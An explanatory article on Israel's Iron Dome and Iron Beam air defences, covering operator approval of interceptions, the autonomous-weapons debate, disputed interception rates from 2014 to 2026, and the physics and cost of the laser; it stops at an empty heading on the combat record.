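# Iron Dome, Iron Beam and Israel's position on autonomous weapons

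## What Iron Dome decides and what its operators decide

Iron Dome is a mobile Israeli air defence system that shoots down short-range rockets, artillery shells and, since 2021, drones. Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, a state-owned arms company, developed it, and the Israeli Air Force operates it. A computer works out where each incoming rocket will land and proposes an interception if the rocket threatens a place that Israel has chosen to protect. In most published accounts a soldier then has a few seconds to approve the shot. Because so much of this sequence is automated, Iron Dome is often cited in debates about autonomous weapons, either as an example of one or as a system that a sensible ban would still allow.

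Israel developed Iron Dome in response to the 2006 Lebanon war, in which the armed movement Hezbollah launched 3,970 rockets into Israel. Of these, 901 landed in population centres, and 44 Israelis died, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a Washington think tank's reference page. Development began in February 2007, according to the trade publication Army Technology. In the final tests, in July 2010, Iron Dome shot down the rockets that posed a threat and let those heading for open fields fall. It made its first combat interception on 7 April 2011, four days after becoming operational, according to Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, a set of 2017 interviews with officers who fire Israel's interceptors.

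An Iron Dome battery has three parts. The radar, made by the Israeli firm Elta, finds and follows objects in the air. The battle management and weapon control system (BMC) is the computer and crew post that predicts impact points, ranks threats and proposes interceptions. Three or four launchers each hold up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. A Tamir is three metres long and, by estimates that CSIS cites, costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000. One battery covers about 150 square kilometres. Iron Dome is the lowest layer of Israel's defences. David's Sling intercepts medium-range missiles and Arrow intercepts long-range ones, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*.

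### From radar contact to launch

When an unguided rocket is fired from Gaza toward an Israeli town, the radar detects it soon after launch and repeatedly measures its position. Once the motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of the path, so the BMC can compute where the rocket will land from a short stretch of track. It compares that point with a map of protected areas. If the rocket is heading for empty ground, the system recommends that the operators save their ammunition, according to AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*.

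Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* gives the fullest description of what happens when the rocket is heading for a protected area. The BMC marks the threat red and, within a few seconds, computes more than 800 possible interceptions to find the best match of target, interceptor, launcher and firing unit. The plan has to destroy the rocket outside the protected area while respecting no-fire zones, keeping clear of friendly aircraft and limiting collateral damage. The system then proposes a plan and requests permission to launch. If the operator approves, firing starts at once. The operator can also pick a different plan from the list, or override the proposal and order the use of a particular launcher or interceptor.

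After launch the Tamir flies towards the planned meeting point while the radar sends it corrections over a datalink. Close to the target its own seeker takes over, the missile manoeuvres, and its warhead explodes near the rocket. (CSIS describes a radar seeker and Army Technology an electro-optic one. Nothing below depends on which is right.)

Defense Update was describing a demonstration, so the sequence is best read as the one the designers intended. Much less is documented about how often crews under fire reject the first plan or even look at the second.

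### How many seconds a person gets

Ignoring air resistance and the time the motor burns, a rocket that leaves the ground at angle θ and lands a distance R away stays in the air for

T = √(2R · tan θ / g)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A rocket that flies 5 kilometres at 45 degrees is up for about 32 seconds. Flatten the shot to 30 degrees and the flight takes 24.

The operator can't use most of that time to decide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the radar takes 4 seconds to detect the rocket and firm up its track, the BMC takes 3 to compute a plan, the Tamir takes 10 to reach the meeting point, and the interception must happen 5 seconds before impact so that the rocket breaks up well above the houses. Together these take up 22 seconds, which leaves the operator 10 seconds for the 45-degree shot and 2 for the 30-degree shot. The 20-degree shot lasts only 19 seconds, too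 short for an interception. After the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, an analysis for CEPA, another Washington think tank, listed short flight times among the tactics militants had used against Iron Dome.

Israeli officers report decision times of the same order. IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, an army publicity piece on the 2014 Gaza war, puts the decision at under seven seconds. Lt. Dima Kisilov, who commanded the shift that intercepted a barrage of four rockets at Eilat in February 2017, told Ynetnews that an officer has 15 seconds at most and usually less; the whole Eilat episode lasted 14 seconds. Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that Brig. Gen. Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defences, gave a figure of five seconds for a suspected launch in 2018 at a range of five kilometres.

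### Does it ever fire on its own?

People who call Iron Dome automatic may mean that it automatically assesses threats, recommends responses, or fires. The first two are well documented. The third doesn't follow from them, since a computer can do both and still wait for a human to press the button. An automatic mode, in the sense used here, is a setting in which a system fires without approval for each shot, though people may still be able to stop it. The Phalanx, a gun that protects warships from missiles at close range, has such a mode. Once the crew activates it, the gun can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament.

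It is hard to establish whether Iron Dome has such a mode. The best general survey, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), describes two modes for air defence systems. The operator must approve every launch in the first, while in the second the system fires within set limits and the operator supervises and can abort. The survey says the choice of mode for missile defences "such as the Patriot system or Iron Dome" depends on the threat and the circumstances, which implies that Iron Dome has both. But the same passage warns that information is too scarce for detailed comparison, and it gives no example of an Iron Dome crew using the second mode.

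Human Rights Watch (2013) listed Iron Dome among weapons that sense an incoming munition and "respond automatically". Its earlier report, *Losing Humanity*, was vaguer. It said that human involvement in such systems, "when it exists at all", consisted of accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds (quoted in Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021).

Liran Antebi, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives a different picture of Israeli practice. In *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Antebi (2018) writes that Israel requires human approval before Iron Dome fires, despite the system's autonomous capabilities. Most air defences of this kind keep a person in the firing decision, according to Antebi, because the states that use them have made "a decision in principle" to do so. Antebi also points to the need to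 check the efficiency, reliability and safety of new systems, to legal concerns, and to a widely shared norm against letting machines make life-or-death decisions. If this is right, the operator is there as a matter of policy, and a government could change the policy without building a new weapon. The evidence is thin, though, because Antebi's footnote for the decision in principle leads back to *Losing Humanity*, the same report that left open whether a human was always involved.

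The soldiers' testimony is firmer. "There's no such thing as auto-pilot," Kisilov told Ynetnews. A battery commander in the IDF piece makes the same point about the 2014 war. Israel Today, which interviewed another operator, reports that soldiers always make the final decision and that a soldier pushes the firing switch. These witnesses are not impartial, since an army wants its soldiers to look indispensable, but their accounts agree, and Kisilov describes specific actions on one night.

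The evidence that Iron Dome fires automatically is weak. A Jerusalem Post reporter who visited a battery in late 2023 wrote that an interceptor leaves "almost immediately" once the conditions for firing are met, and that the soldiers beside the launchers get no warning. This suggests automatic fire, but the same article places the battle management centre at another site, so those soldiers would be surprised whether or not an operator there approved the launch. The description in Army Technology goes straight from a calculated threat to a launch command without mentioning an operator, but the writer may just have left the operator out.

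Israeli operators probably approved each Iron Dome engagement as normal practice at least through the 2010s, though the system can probably fire without approval. No good public evidence shows whether crews have ever let it do so, including during the far larger attacks since 2023. Ynetnews' *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* shows that people were still running an interception management centre during the June 2025 war with Iran, but people supervise the system whether or not they approve each engagement, so this does not show which mode was in use. The record is clearer for Arrow, whose battle management centre supports manual and fully automated modes, according to Manara Magazine's *Iran-Israel Conflict Raises Questions on Effectiveness of AI-Integrated Air Defence Systems*.

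The same caution applies to claims that Iron Dome runs on artificial intelligence, at least if that means machine learning. According to SIPRI, air defence systems generally identify threats by trajectory and speed, and they still work on the same principle as the first automatic one, which American engineers built during the Second World War. A system can extrapolate a ballistic path using physics and pick the best of 800 candidate interceptions by optimisation, without a model that learns from data. The CEPA analysis calls Iron Dome an AI system and refers in passing to its "training", but most of what it describes is a set of pre-programmed parameters. An article in The Jerusalem Post uses Iron Dome as its example of a system that is automated but not autonomous.

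The step-by-step accounts of Iron Dome cover only ballistic targets, which leaves open how the system handles drones. A drone can turn, so it has no ballistic impact point to compute, and the BMC must estimate where it is going in some other way. A learned classifier would be useful here. Israel tested Iron Dome against drones and cruise missiles in March 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Achieves Major Advancement in Iron Dome Defense System* (2025). A test announced in July 2026 added the Iron Beam laser under the control of the same BMC, according to Molinelli's *Israel announces new upgrades for IRON DOME* (2026).

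### What approval can and cannot catch

At Eilat, saying yes within seven seconds seems to have been a decision. Kisilov told Ynetnews that the display shows birds and clouds as well as rockets, and that some real rockets are part of fighting inside the Sinai and threaten nobody in Israel. Before firing, he asked the technician what he saw on his screen, which showed slightly different data. Their information was partly independent, and this short check could have led to a decision not to fire.

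On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome's radar identified machine-gun fire from Gaza as rockets heading for the community of Zikim, and the battery launched interceptors. It fired 10 according to Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, and about 20 according to Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. The air force had raised the system's sensitivity beforehand because demonstrations were planned along the Gaza border. Haimovich denied any human or technical error and said the battery commander had decided properly, since the army takes no chances with civilians in quiet times.

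Haimovich was probably right about the commander, but human approval still filtered out nothing that night. The commander had five seconds, a track that looked ballistic and a standing policy of shooting when in doubt, so a refusal would have been strange. People had made the important decision earlier, when they had time to think and chose to turn up the sensitivity.

Operators can sometimes correct a mistake after launch. During a false alarm in November 2015, soldiers quickly decided to fire at a target that did not exist, then triggered the interceptor's self-destruct mechanism, according to *Ostrzał, którego nie było* (2015), an article in the Polish magazine Altair. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) traces the launch to gunfire inside Gaza and to high sensitivity after an upgrade.

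Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, have argued at greatest length that this kind of approval can become meaningless. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, including Iron Dome, using manufacturers' marketing, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. For each system they recorded which functions run automatically and, where they could find the figures, how fast it responds and how many targets it handles at once, as rough signs of how much room a human has to act. They then examined five shootdowns in detail. They conclude that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, and that this role is both minimal and impossibly complex. The operator has little to do until a decision is needed, and then has to know how the system picks targets, what is going on around it, and whether to distrust what it shows.

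Their best-known case is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The aircraft appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47 and the decision to fire came at 10:51. In between, Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the crew told him the contact was descending when it was actually climbing. A nearby frigate without Aegis, USS Sides, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the contact wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. SIPRI classes the disaster as a human failure, since Aegis had correctly reported a climbing aircraft on a civilian frequency. Bode and Watts put more weight on how the system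 presented its information to a crew under stress. On either reading, human approval failed to protect the passengers, even though this crew had four minutes.

In the two Patriot cases, both from the 2003 Iraq war, batteries of the American system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Bode and Watts quote a description of the Patriot as "nearly autonomous", with only the final launch decision left to a person. The published sequence for Iron Dome leaves its operator much the same role. Bode and Watts also cite John Hawley, a Patriot specialist, who warned against reducing the operator to a "warm body" in front of a console.

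None of the five shootdowns involved Iron Dome, and every target had people aboard. Bode and Watts chose these cases because something went wrong, so they can show how approval fails but not how often it works. They also say that technical capabilities and rules of engagement are largely secret and that their catalogue entries are indicative.

Defenders of Iron Dome point out that its target is normally a rocket with nobody aboard, and that people exercise most of their control before the rocket flies. They choose the protected areas, the no-fire zones, the system's sensitivity and the order of priority between a city and a field. A commander also decides when to activate the system and can stop it. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepted a version of this argument in 2020. As Bode and Watts report with some dismay, the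 campaign reasoned that Iron Dome seems to stay within meaningful human control because it works within tight parameters, targets munitions and allows a human override.

The reply is mostly convincing for unguided rockets, because airliners don't fly ballistic arcs and the direct harm from a mistaken launch is usually limited to wasted money and a frightened town. After the 2018 false alarm, however, Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions in what Gross describes as retaliation. The reply is less convincing for drones, because a slow object on a level course could also be a light aircraft. When Iron Dome is used against drones, the safety of people in the air depends on the no-fire zones and on someone keeping them up to date.

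The reply also barely covers the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a dangerous rocket. Operator approval guards against wrongful launches, but it does much less to prevent this mistake, because a system that waits for approval does nothing by default. If the BMC wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, no interceptor is launched unless an operator notices the error and intervenes, and people where the rocket lands may be hurt or killed.

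Large salvos put the most strain on human approval. Militants in Gaza fired as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021, according to CEPA. If a third of them threatened protected areas and arrived within a minute, one operator would have about 1.4 seconds for each approval. Four operators sharing the work evenly would have under six seconds for each. Kisilov's crew handled four rockets in 14 seconds. Israel has not published whether a crew facing forty rockets approves interceptions one at a time, approves them as a batch or switches to an automatic mode.

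## How Israel's air defences performed in mass attacks

Israel usually sums up a mass attack with the interception rate, the percentage of threats that its defences destroyed. This rate depends on which threats are counted. Suppose militants launch 1,000 rockets in a night. The BMC predicts that 400 of them will land in protected areas and ignores the other 600. The batteries fire at 380 of the 400 and destroy 360, so 40 get through. Israel could correctly report that it destroyed 36% of the rockets launched, 90% of those that threatened protected areas, or about 95% of those it engaged.

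The published figures for the 2014 Gaza war vary just as widely. Armstrong's *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* cites an army count that militants had fired 3,356 rockets by 4 August, of which Iron Dome had intercepted 578 and 116 had hit populated areas. By that count, Iron Dome intercepted 17% of all rockets fired, or 83% of those that were either intercepted or hit a populated area. A count for the whole war found that the batteries intercepted 735 of the 799 rockets and shells they engaged, or 92%.

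The rate also depends on the BMC's predictions. If the computer wrongly marks a rocket as a threat and a Tamir destroys it, the rate goes up although nobody was in danger. Suppose that 200 of the 360 rockets destroyed in the example would have landed in fields. Then only 200 rockets were real threats, the defence stopped 160 of them, and the rate falls from 90% to 80%. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because they can't see where a destroyed rocket would have landed.

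### The dispute over the early record

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of American missile defence, argued that Iron Dome hardly worked at all. A Tamir explodes beside its target, and a rocket carries its warhead at the front. If the Tamir arrives from behind or from the side, Postol reasoned, the fragments tear up an empty motor tube while the warhead falls and explodes anyway. From videos of interceptions he judged that at most 20% of engagements were head-on. He gave those a 30% to 60% chance of destroying the warhead and counted every other engagement as a failure:

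0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

That gives 6% to 12%. Tucker (2014) reports in *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* that he settled on "five percent or less" because he thought the true share of head-on engagements was below 20%. He credited Israel's low casualties to its warning system rather than to Iron Dome.

This result depends mainly on the zero chance of success that Postol assigned to side and rear approaches. If those approaches had an even chance of success, the same formula would give about 50%. According to Armstrong, Richard Lloyd, a warhead specialist who also worked from footage, put the rate at 30% to 40%.

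The footage was poor evidence. In *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?*, Shapir (2013) answered an earlier version of the argument, about the November 2012 fighting in Gaza. Civilians had filmed the clips on their phones, usually from unknown places and in unknown directions, and several clips might show the same interception. Postol and his colleagues had looked for a second explosion, from the rocket's own warhead, and found none. Shapir replied that the two explosions would come less than a thousandth of a second apart, too close for a phone camera to separate.

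The critics also pointed out that Israeli police had counted 109 rockets in built-up areas in 2012, while the army had counted only 58. Shapir suggested that the police figure included fragments and duds that citizens had reported by phone, and noted that Iron Dome did not cover every town. Both explanations are reasonable, but he had no data to show how much of the difference they explained.

In *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War*, Rubin (2015) calculated that it took 79 rockets to kill one person in Israel in 2006, before Iron Dome existed, 320 in 2012 and 1,500 in 2014. He argued that shelters and warheads had changed little, so the interceptors must explain the fall in deaths per rocket. Uzi Rubin had founded Israel's missile defence organisation, so he was not a neutral party. His 2014 figure also rests on two deaths, and a third would have cut it to 1,000.

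Rubin's city figures are harder to dismiss. In Ashdod, Iron Dome intercepted 170 rockets and 15 hit residential areas, a rate of 92%. Postol's estimate implies that nearly all of those 170 warheads survived. If so, Ashdod should have suffered far more explosions, unless most of the rockets were heading for open ground. In the Tel Aviv area, Iron Dome intercepted 66 rockets and 3 hit residential areas, a rate of 96%. Rubin attributed the higher rate to Israel firing two Tamirs at each target there instead of one. But if each shot failed independently 8% of the time, two shots would let through fewer than 1% of rockets. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some misses had a common cause that a second Tamir could not fix.

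Postol told Tucker that if Iron Dome worked, property damage should have fallen, and Israel could release its insurance claims to prove it. Armstrong later used such claims to separate the effect of interceptors from that of shelters. Shelters protect only the people inside, while interceptions also protect property, so better shelters alone should reduce casualties without changing damage claims much. The table gives rates calculated from Armstrong's counts.

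| War | Rockets arriving | Killed or wounded per 100 rockets | Damage claims per 100 rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon 2006, no Iron Dome | 3,970 | 39 | 671 |
| Gaza 2008–09, no Iron Dome | 617 | 23 | 239 |
| Gaza 2012, Iron Dome | 1,354 | 18 | 290 |
| Gaza 2014, Iron Dome | 2,968 | 3 | 116 |

Rubin left out the 2008–09 war. Including it makes Iron Dome's first large test, in 2012, look much less impressive, because claims per rocket were higher that year than in 2008–09, when there were no interceptors. By 2014, claims per rocket had fallen by half from the 2008–09 level, and casualties had fallen by almost nine tenths. After adjusting for warhead size, Armstrong estimated that Iron Dome stopped less than 32% of dangerous rockets in 2012 but 59% to 75% in 2014. Better civil defence separately cut casualties by 57% to 75% in 2014.

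Armstrong's rates cover the whole country, including places with no battery nearby, so they should be lower than the army's. Part of the gap may also come from rockets that the BMC wrongly classed as threats, according to INFORMS, the operations research society that published an earlier study by Armstrong. Armstrong warns that his method shows correlation, not cause, but his analysis is still the best public evidence on the early record. It firmly rules out a rate of 5% for 2014 and casts equally strong doubt on the army's figure for 2012.

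### 7 October 2023

Hamas fired about 3,700 rockets in the first four hours of its attack on southern Israel, 1,400 of them in the first 20 minutes. Early in the war The Jerusalem Post put the four-hour figure at around 3,000 and reported that the defences had shot down the "vast majority" of rockets that threatened civilians. The army's later inquiry, however, found that the defences failed to intercept half of the rockets fired, according to a report by Israel's Channel 12 cited in JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7*.

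It is unclear whether Iron Dome intercepted half of all 3,700 rockets or half of a smaller group. Israel National News, summarising the air force's investigation, appears to say that Hamas aimed about 1,000 of the 3,700 at the communities and army posts around Gaza, and that Iron Dome intercepted about 500 of those. This is more plausible, because a full battery holds at most 80 Tamir interceptors and Israel had only a few batteries in the south that morning. Even if no shot missed, intercepting half of all 3,700 rockets would have used more than 23 full loads, while intercepting 500 would have used between six and seven. Even then, 50% is not the interception rate for threatening rockets, since some of the 1,000 were probably heading for open ground.

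The inquiry found several causes. Some batteries near Gaza broke down in the first minutes and intercepted nothing, while others ran out of interceptors. Hamas fighters had cut the supply routes, and an officer and two soldiers died trying to resupply the batteries. In *Israel’s Iron Dome system overwhelmed on October 7, inquiry reveals*, Tollast (2025) describes resupply as the critical shortfall. The sirens did sound on time, and JNS credits them with limiting rocket deaths to 14, seven of them in Bedouin communities without shelters.

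The army concluded that it should deploy more batteries even during long quiet periods. Ynetnews' *Flying blind* reports that the air force also wants faster resupply and twice the stockpile of missile defences.

### Iran's two attacks in 2024

On the night of 13–14 April 2024, Iran launched 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israeli army spokesman Daniel Hagari said Israel and its allies had intercepted 99% of them. Most of the breakdown also comes from him. Ben Kimon's *Israel and Allies Intercepted 99 Percent of Over 300 Iranian Drones* reported that no drone or cruise missile entered Israel and that fighter jets shot down about 25 of the cruise missiles outside its borders. Arrow was effective against many of the ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024). American forces reportedly shot down around 70 of the weapons,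 and USIP also credits British and Jordanian forces with major help.

Several ballistic missiles got through and slightly damaged an air base, according to Fortune (2024). A seven-year-old girl in a Bedouin town was badly hurt. A 99% interception rate would let through only about three of some 320 weapons, so "several" ballistic missiles would account for all of them, and the rate for ballistic missiles alone must have been lower than 99%.

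The defenders also had plenty of time, because a propeller drone needs five hours or more to cover the 1,000 kilometres from Iran. That is long enough to get jets into the air and agree with allies on who covers which area. Aircraft, Arrow and foreign forces were mainly responsible for the success in April 2024, so the attack provides little evidence about Iron Dome's performance and even less about whether a battery should fire without operator approval.

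The attack of 1 October 2024 came with much less warning. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, by the Israeli army's first count, and no slow drones. Such missiles arrive in roughly 12 minutes. Israel relied mainly on its long-range defences, and two American destroyers fired about a dozen interceptors, according to the Pentagon. The army said it had intercepted a large number of missiles but gave no percentage, and it acknowledged hits on its air bases. Analysts later counted about 30 impacts at the Nevatim base in satellite images. The attack killed one person, a Palestinian man near Jericho. Nobody outside the army can work out an interception rate, because it isn't clear how many of the missiles that landed had got past an interceptor and how many the defenders had chosen to let fall.

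### The drone at Binyamina

On 13 October, a single Hezbollah drone did more harm to people in Israel than all of Iran's missiles had on 1 October. It hit the dining hall of an army training base near Binyamina, south of Haifa, killing four soldiers and wounding about 60. According to the army's initial account, two drones crossed from Lebanon over the sea, and air defences shot one down. Aircraft chased the other until it disappeared from radar, and the army assumed it had crashed. No siren sounded at the base.

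Radar can identify a rocket by its speed and arc, but a drone may be no bigger or faster than a large bird, and it can fly low enough for hills and buildings to hide it. To keep the screen readable, a radar has to filter out weak and slow echoes, most of which come from birds, weather and traffic. A filter that is too strict also removes drones, but if the air force loosens it too much, it gets false alarms like the one of March 2018.

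Even a steady track doesn't identify the object. Israel flies many drones and light aircraft of its own, and without a ballistic impact point, the crew needs other evidence, such as a camera image, a transponder signal or confirmation from air traffic control that no friendly aircraft are in the area. At Binyamina, the defenders seem to have identified the drone correctly and then lost it, so the failure was one of detection.

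### The wars of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel fought Iran for 12 days. By Israeli counts, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and around 1,000 drones, and the defences stopped 86% of the missiles they tried to intercept and 99% of the drones. About 30 missiles hit populated areas, and the attacks killed roughly 30 people. As in April 2024, jets, helicopters and long-range interceptors made most of the interceptions.

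According to Ynetnews' *IDF on morning barrages*, Iran fired about 20 missiles in the last hours before the ceasefire, in barrages of only a few each rather than in numbers meant to saturate the defences. It aimed first at the Dimona area, then at the north and then at the south again. The army admitted that its Home Front Command, which tells civilians when to shelter, had wrongly lifted all restrictions partway through. This was a human error in the warning system that faster interceptors would not have corrected.

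In the 2026 war with Iran and Hezbollah, Israel claimed an interception rate of 92%. This may not be comparable with the earlier 86%, because the 92% covers missiles and drones together, according to Manara Magazine. If a defence stops 86% of 500 missiles and 99% of 500 drones, its combined rate is 92.5%, even if none of its systems has improved.

The supply of interceptors was the main worry in this war. Manara Magazine cites reports that Israel used more than 81% of its Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 interceptors early on. Israel has not confirmed that figure, and both sides have reason to distort stock levels. Manara Magazine also writes that Israel began using David's Sling against medium-range ballistic missiles from Iran, which it was not designed to intercept. The magazine links the system's lower success rate to hits on Dimona, Tel Aviv and the Haifa oil refineries.

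The air force explained the hits on Dimona and the nearby town of Arad differently. According to Hidabroot's *IDF*, the air force's preliminary probe found that crews had tried to intercept both missiles and failed because of a rare chain of circumstances, not a systemic fault. Both accounts could be true. If crews fired David's Sling because Arrow interceptors were running short, the shortage helped cause what looks in the records like an ordinary miss.

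The shortage seems to have affected Arrow more than Iron Dome. During the same conflict, Israel sent Iron Dome batteries and crews to the United Arab Emirates, according to the US ambassador to Israel (quoted in *Iran conflict 2026*, Binnie, 2026). *Iron Dome's next leap* (Bihler, 2026) reports that officials are nevertheless trying to speed up interceptor production in Israel and the United States, and that tests in June 2026 included changes to help Iron Dome cope with the pace and scale of heavy fire.

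Hezbollah also used small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They are smaller than the drone that hit Binyamina and often fly only a short distance, so they are harder to spot and defenders have less time to identify them. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported that Israel was far better prepared for them than it had been early in the year but was still learning. The national rate of 92% doesn't show how well the defences worked against these drones, because a few hundred of them would barely affect a total that includes every other threat.

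### Did waiting for an operator cost an interception?

An air defence can fail because it doesn't detect a threat, loses track of it, can't identify it, runs out of interceptors, or has to wait too long for someone to decide. Firing without human approval would mainly help with the last of these. Israel's published explanations mostly give other causes: a lost track at Binyamina, and breakdowns and empty launchers on 7 October.

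Evidence from smaller attacks supports the same conclusion. In a barrage from Gaza in 2023, Iron Dome shot down four rockets while five hit populated areas, a rate of 44%, according to The Times of Israel's *Army reportedly looking into why Iron Dome missing missiles*. The air force traced the misses to a technical fault, and the rate rose to 90.5% after the repair, Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage* reports. The army had earlier investigated why Iron Dome did not engage several rockets at all, as would be expected if a crew had hesitated too long. It blamed "technical and operational components" and ruled out human error, according to Israel National News.

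None of these explanations includes late approval as a cause of a miss, but this is weak evidence that it never was one. The air force investigated itself and released only summaries, and a phrase like "operational components" could cover a slow decision. A delay might also arguably not count as an error, for example if an officer took eight seconds to decide when only seven were available. Settling the question would require the times of each request for permission to fire and each reply, both for rockets that got through and for those that didn't.

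Slow approval is most likely to have mattered in the first 20 minutes of 7 October, when Hamas was firing 70 rockets a minute and some batteries still had interceptors. But for a battery that later ran out, faster approval would mainly have changed which rockets it stopped, not how many. A battery that has 80 Tamir interceptors, fires one at each rocket and hits nine times in ten will stop about 72 rockets. If its crew approves each launch in one second instead of five, it stops the same number but runs out sooner.

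## Iron Beam: how the laser works and why it has been little used

Iron Beam is a ground-based laser that Israel has been developing for more than a decade to work beside Iron Dome. Its attraction is that it needs only electricity to fire, so it could in principle keep shooting for as long as it has power and stays cool, whereas an Iron Dome battery has to be resupplied after firing its 80 Tamirs. Rafael leads the project, and another Israeli firm, Elbit Systems, supplies the laser source. The army calls it Or Eitan (Eitan's Light), after Captain Eitan Oster, who died in southern Lebanon in October 2024 and whose father helped to develop it, according to Janes.

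### From radar contact to burn-through

As with Iron Dome, an engagement begins with a radar track. Iron Beam's infrared sensors then find and follow the target, and the system points an infrared beam of about 100 kilowatts at one spot on it. The beam heats that spot until a critical part fails, such as the motor, the fuel system or a control surface. Rajan Kochhar, a retired major general quoted in Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026), summarizes the sequence as "sensor-track-point-dwell-kill".

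The main difficulty is keeping the beam concentrated, because air of uneven temperature bends light and spreads the spot over several kilometres. Adaptive optics correct for this by measuring the distortion and reshaping a mirror many times a second. The smaller Iron Beam-M also has a fast steering mirror to follow the target's movements, according to Army Recognition's *Israel's Iron Beam Laser Linked to First Combat Intercepts of Hezbollah Rockets*. Nobody could make these adjustments by hand, so a machine has to do the fine aiming whether a person or a computer decides to fire. The crew or the computer also has to confirm the kill before the beam moves on, presumably from the infrared picture, which would show the target burning, breaking up or falling off course.

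The dwell time is the number of seconds for which the beam must stay on the spot. Iron Beam's design figure is four to five seconds from locking on, at ranges of up to 10 kilometres, according to Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*. It can't be the same at every range, though, because even a perfect beam spreads. The smallest spot that a round mirror can produce has a diameter of about

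d = 2.44 · λ · L / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the target and D the diameter of the mirror. Iron Beam-M has a 250-millimetre beam director. If its wavelength is about one micrometre, which is typical of such lasers, the spot is about 5 centimetres wide at 5 kilometres and 10 centimetres wide at 10. The same power then heats four times the area, so the dwell time is at least four times as long, even in clear air.

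Fog, dust, smoke and heavy rain often scatter or absorb the laser's light. The beam can also distort itself by heating the dust in its path, which DW calls thermal blooming. Clouds and hills block it altogether. TWZ's *Israel's Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* quotes Brig. Gen. Yaniv Rotem, who told The Times of Israel, "We can only shoot down with a laser what we can see." Army Recognition puts the effective range at between 7 and 10 kilometres. A laser with a range of 7 kilometres covers about half the area of one with a range of 10.

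Heat also limits the laser. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes in *What happened to Iron Beam?* that the laser turns only 30% of its energy into light. A 100-kilowatt beam would therefore draw about 333 kilowatts and leave about 233 kilowatts of heat to remove. Little is public about how many shots such a weapon can fire before it must cool down, according to Open Forum's *Israel's "Iron Beam"*.

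Israeli accounts differ on which targets the laser works against. The Defence Ministry says the laser shot down rockets, mortar shells and drones in trials. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, told Globes in March 2026 that it was relevant only against drones and "certainly not against rockets". Success in trials doesn't settle this, because testers choose the weather and know when the rocket is coming.

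### How many targets one beam can treat

One beam can engage one target at a time. If each target needs a dwell time of t seconds and the system needs s seconds to confirm the kill and lock on to the next one, then n targets take

n · t + (n − 1) · s

seconds. Suppose that t is 5 and s is 2. The beam can treat eight targets in a minute, since eight take 54 seconds and nine would take 61. If haze doubles the dwell time to 10 seconds, the number falls to five.

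But few targets are exposed to the laser for a full minute. Rockets flying at 500 metres per second cover the last 10 kilometres in 20 seconds, so the laser can engage three from a salvo that arrives together. Drones flying at 50 metres per second take 200 seconds, long enough for the laser to engage 28 if it has a clear line of sight the whole way and doesn't overheat. If the drones come over a ridge 2 kilometres away, the laser has 40 seconds and can engage six.

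So a single laser works best against slow drones arriving a few at a time. It is badly suited to saturation attacks, even though its unlimited ammunition seems to solve that problem. Kalisky says that defeating a swarm would currently take many lasers working together. More power would help by shortening the dwell time, and he says American developers are aiming for 500 kilowatts.

### What a shot costs

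A laser shot costs an estimated $2.50 to $3.50 or so, according to TWZ, against roughly $50,000 for a Tamir. The low figure is believable because drawing 333 kilowatts for five seconds uses less than half a kilowatt-hour, which costs a few cents. The rest could cover cooling and wear.

However, each laser unit is expensive. Globes gives a price in the tens of millions of shekels, while Calcalist's *Israel's Iron Beam laser system intercepts Hezbollah rockets from Lebanon* gives several tens of millions of dollars, about three times as much. A $30 million unit has to replace 600 Tamirs to pay for itself, and a unit priced at 30 million shekels (around $10 million) has to replace 200.

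The air force has said it needs 14 batteries for the laser to make a significant difference. If a battery means one unit, 14 would cost $420 million at the higher price, as much as 8,400 Tamirs. By comparison, Iron Dome has intercepted a little over 10,000 rockets since 2011, according to Calcalist. These sums leave out crews, maintenance and the billions of shekels already spent on development, and Kochav has complained that people who promise very cheap interceptions ignore such costs. But a crew that would have fired two Tamirs at a target saves twice as much by using the beam. And when interceptors are running short, saving one may be worth more than its price.

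### The combat record

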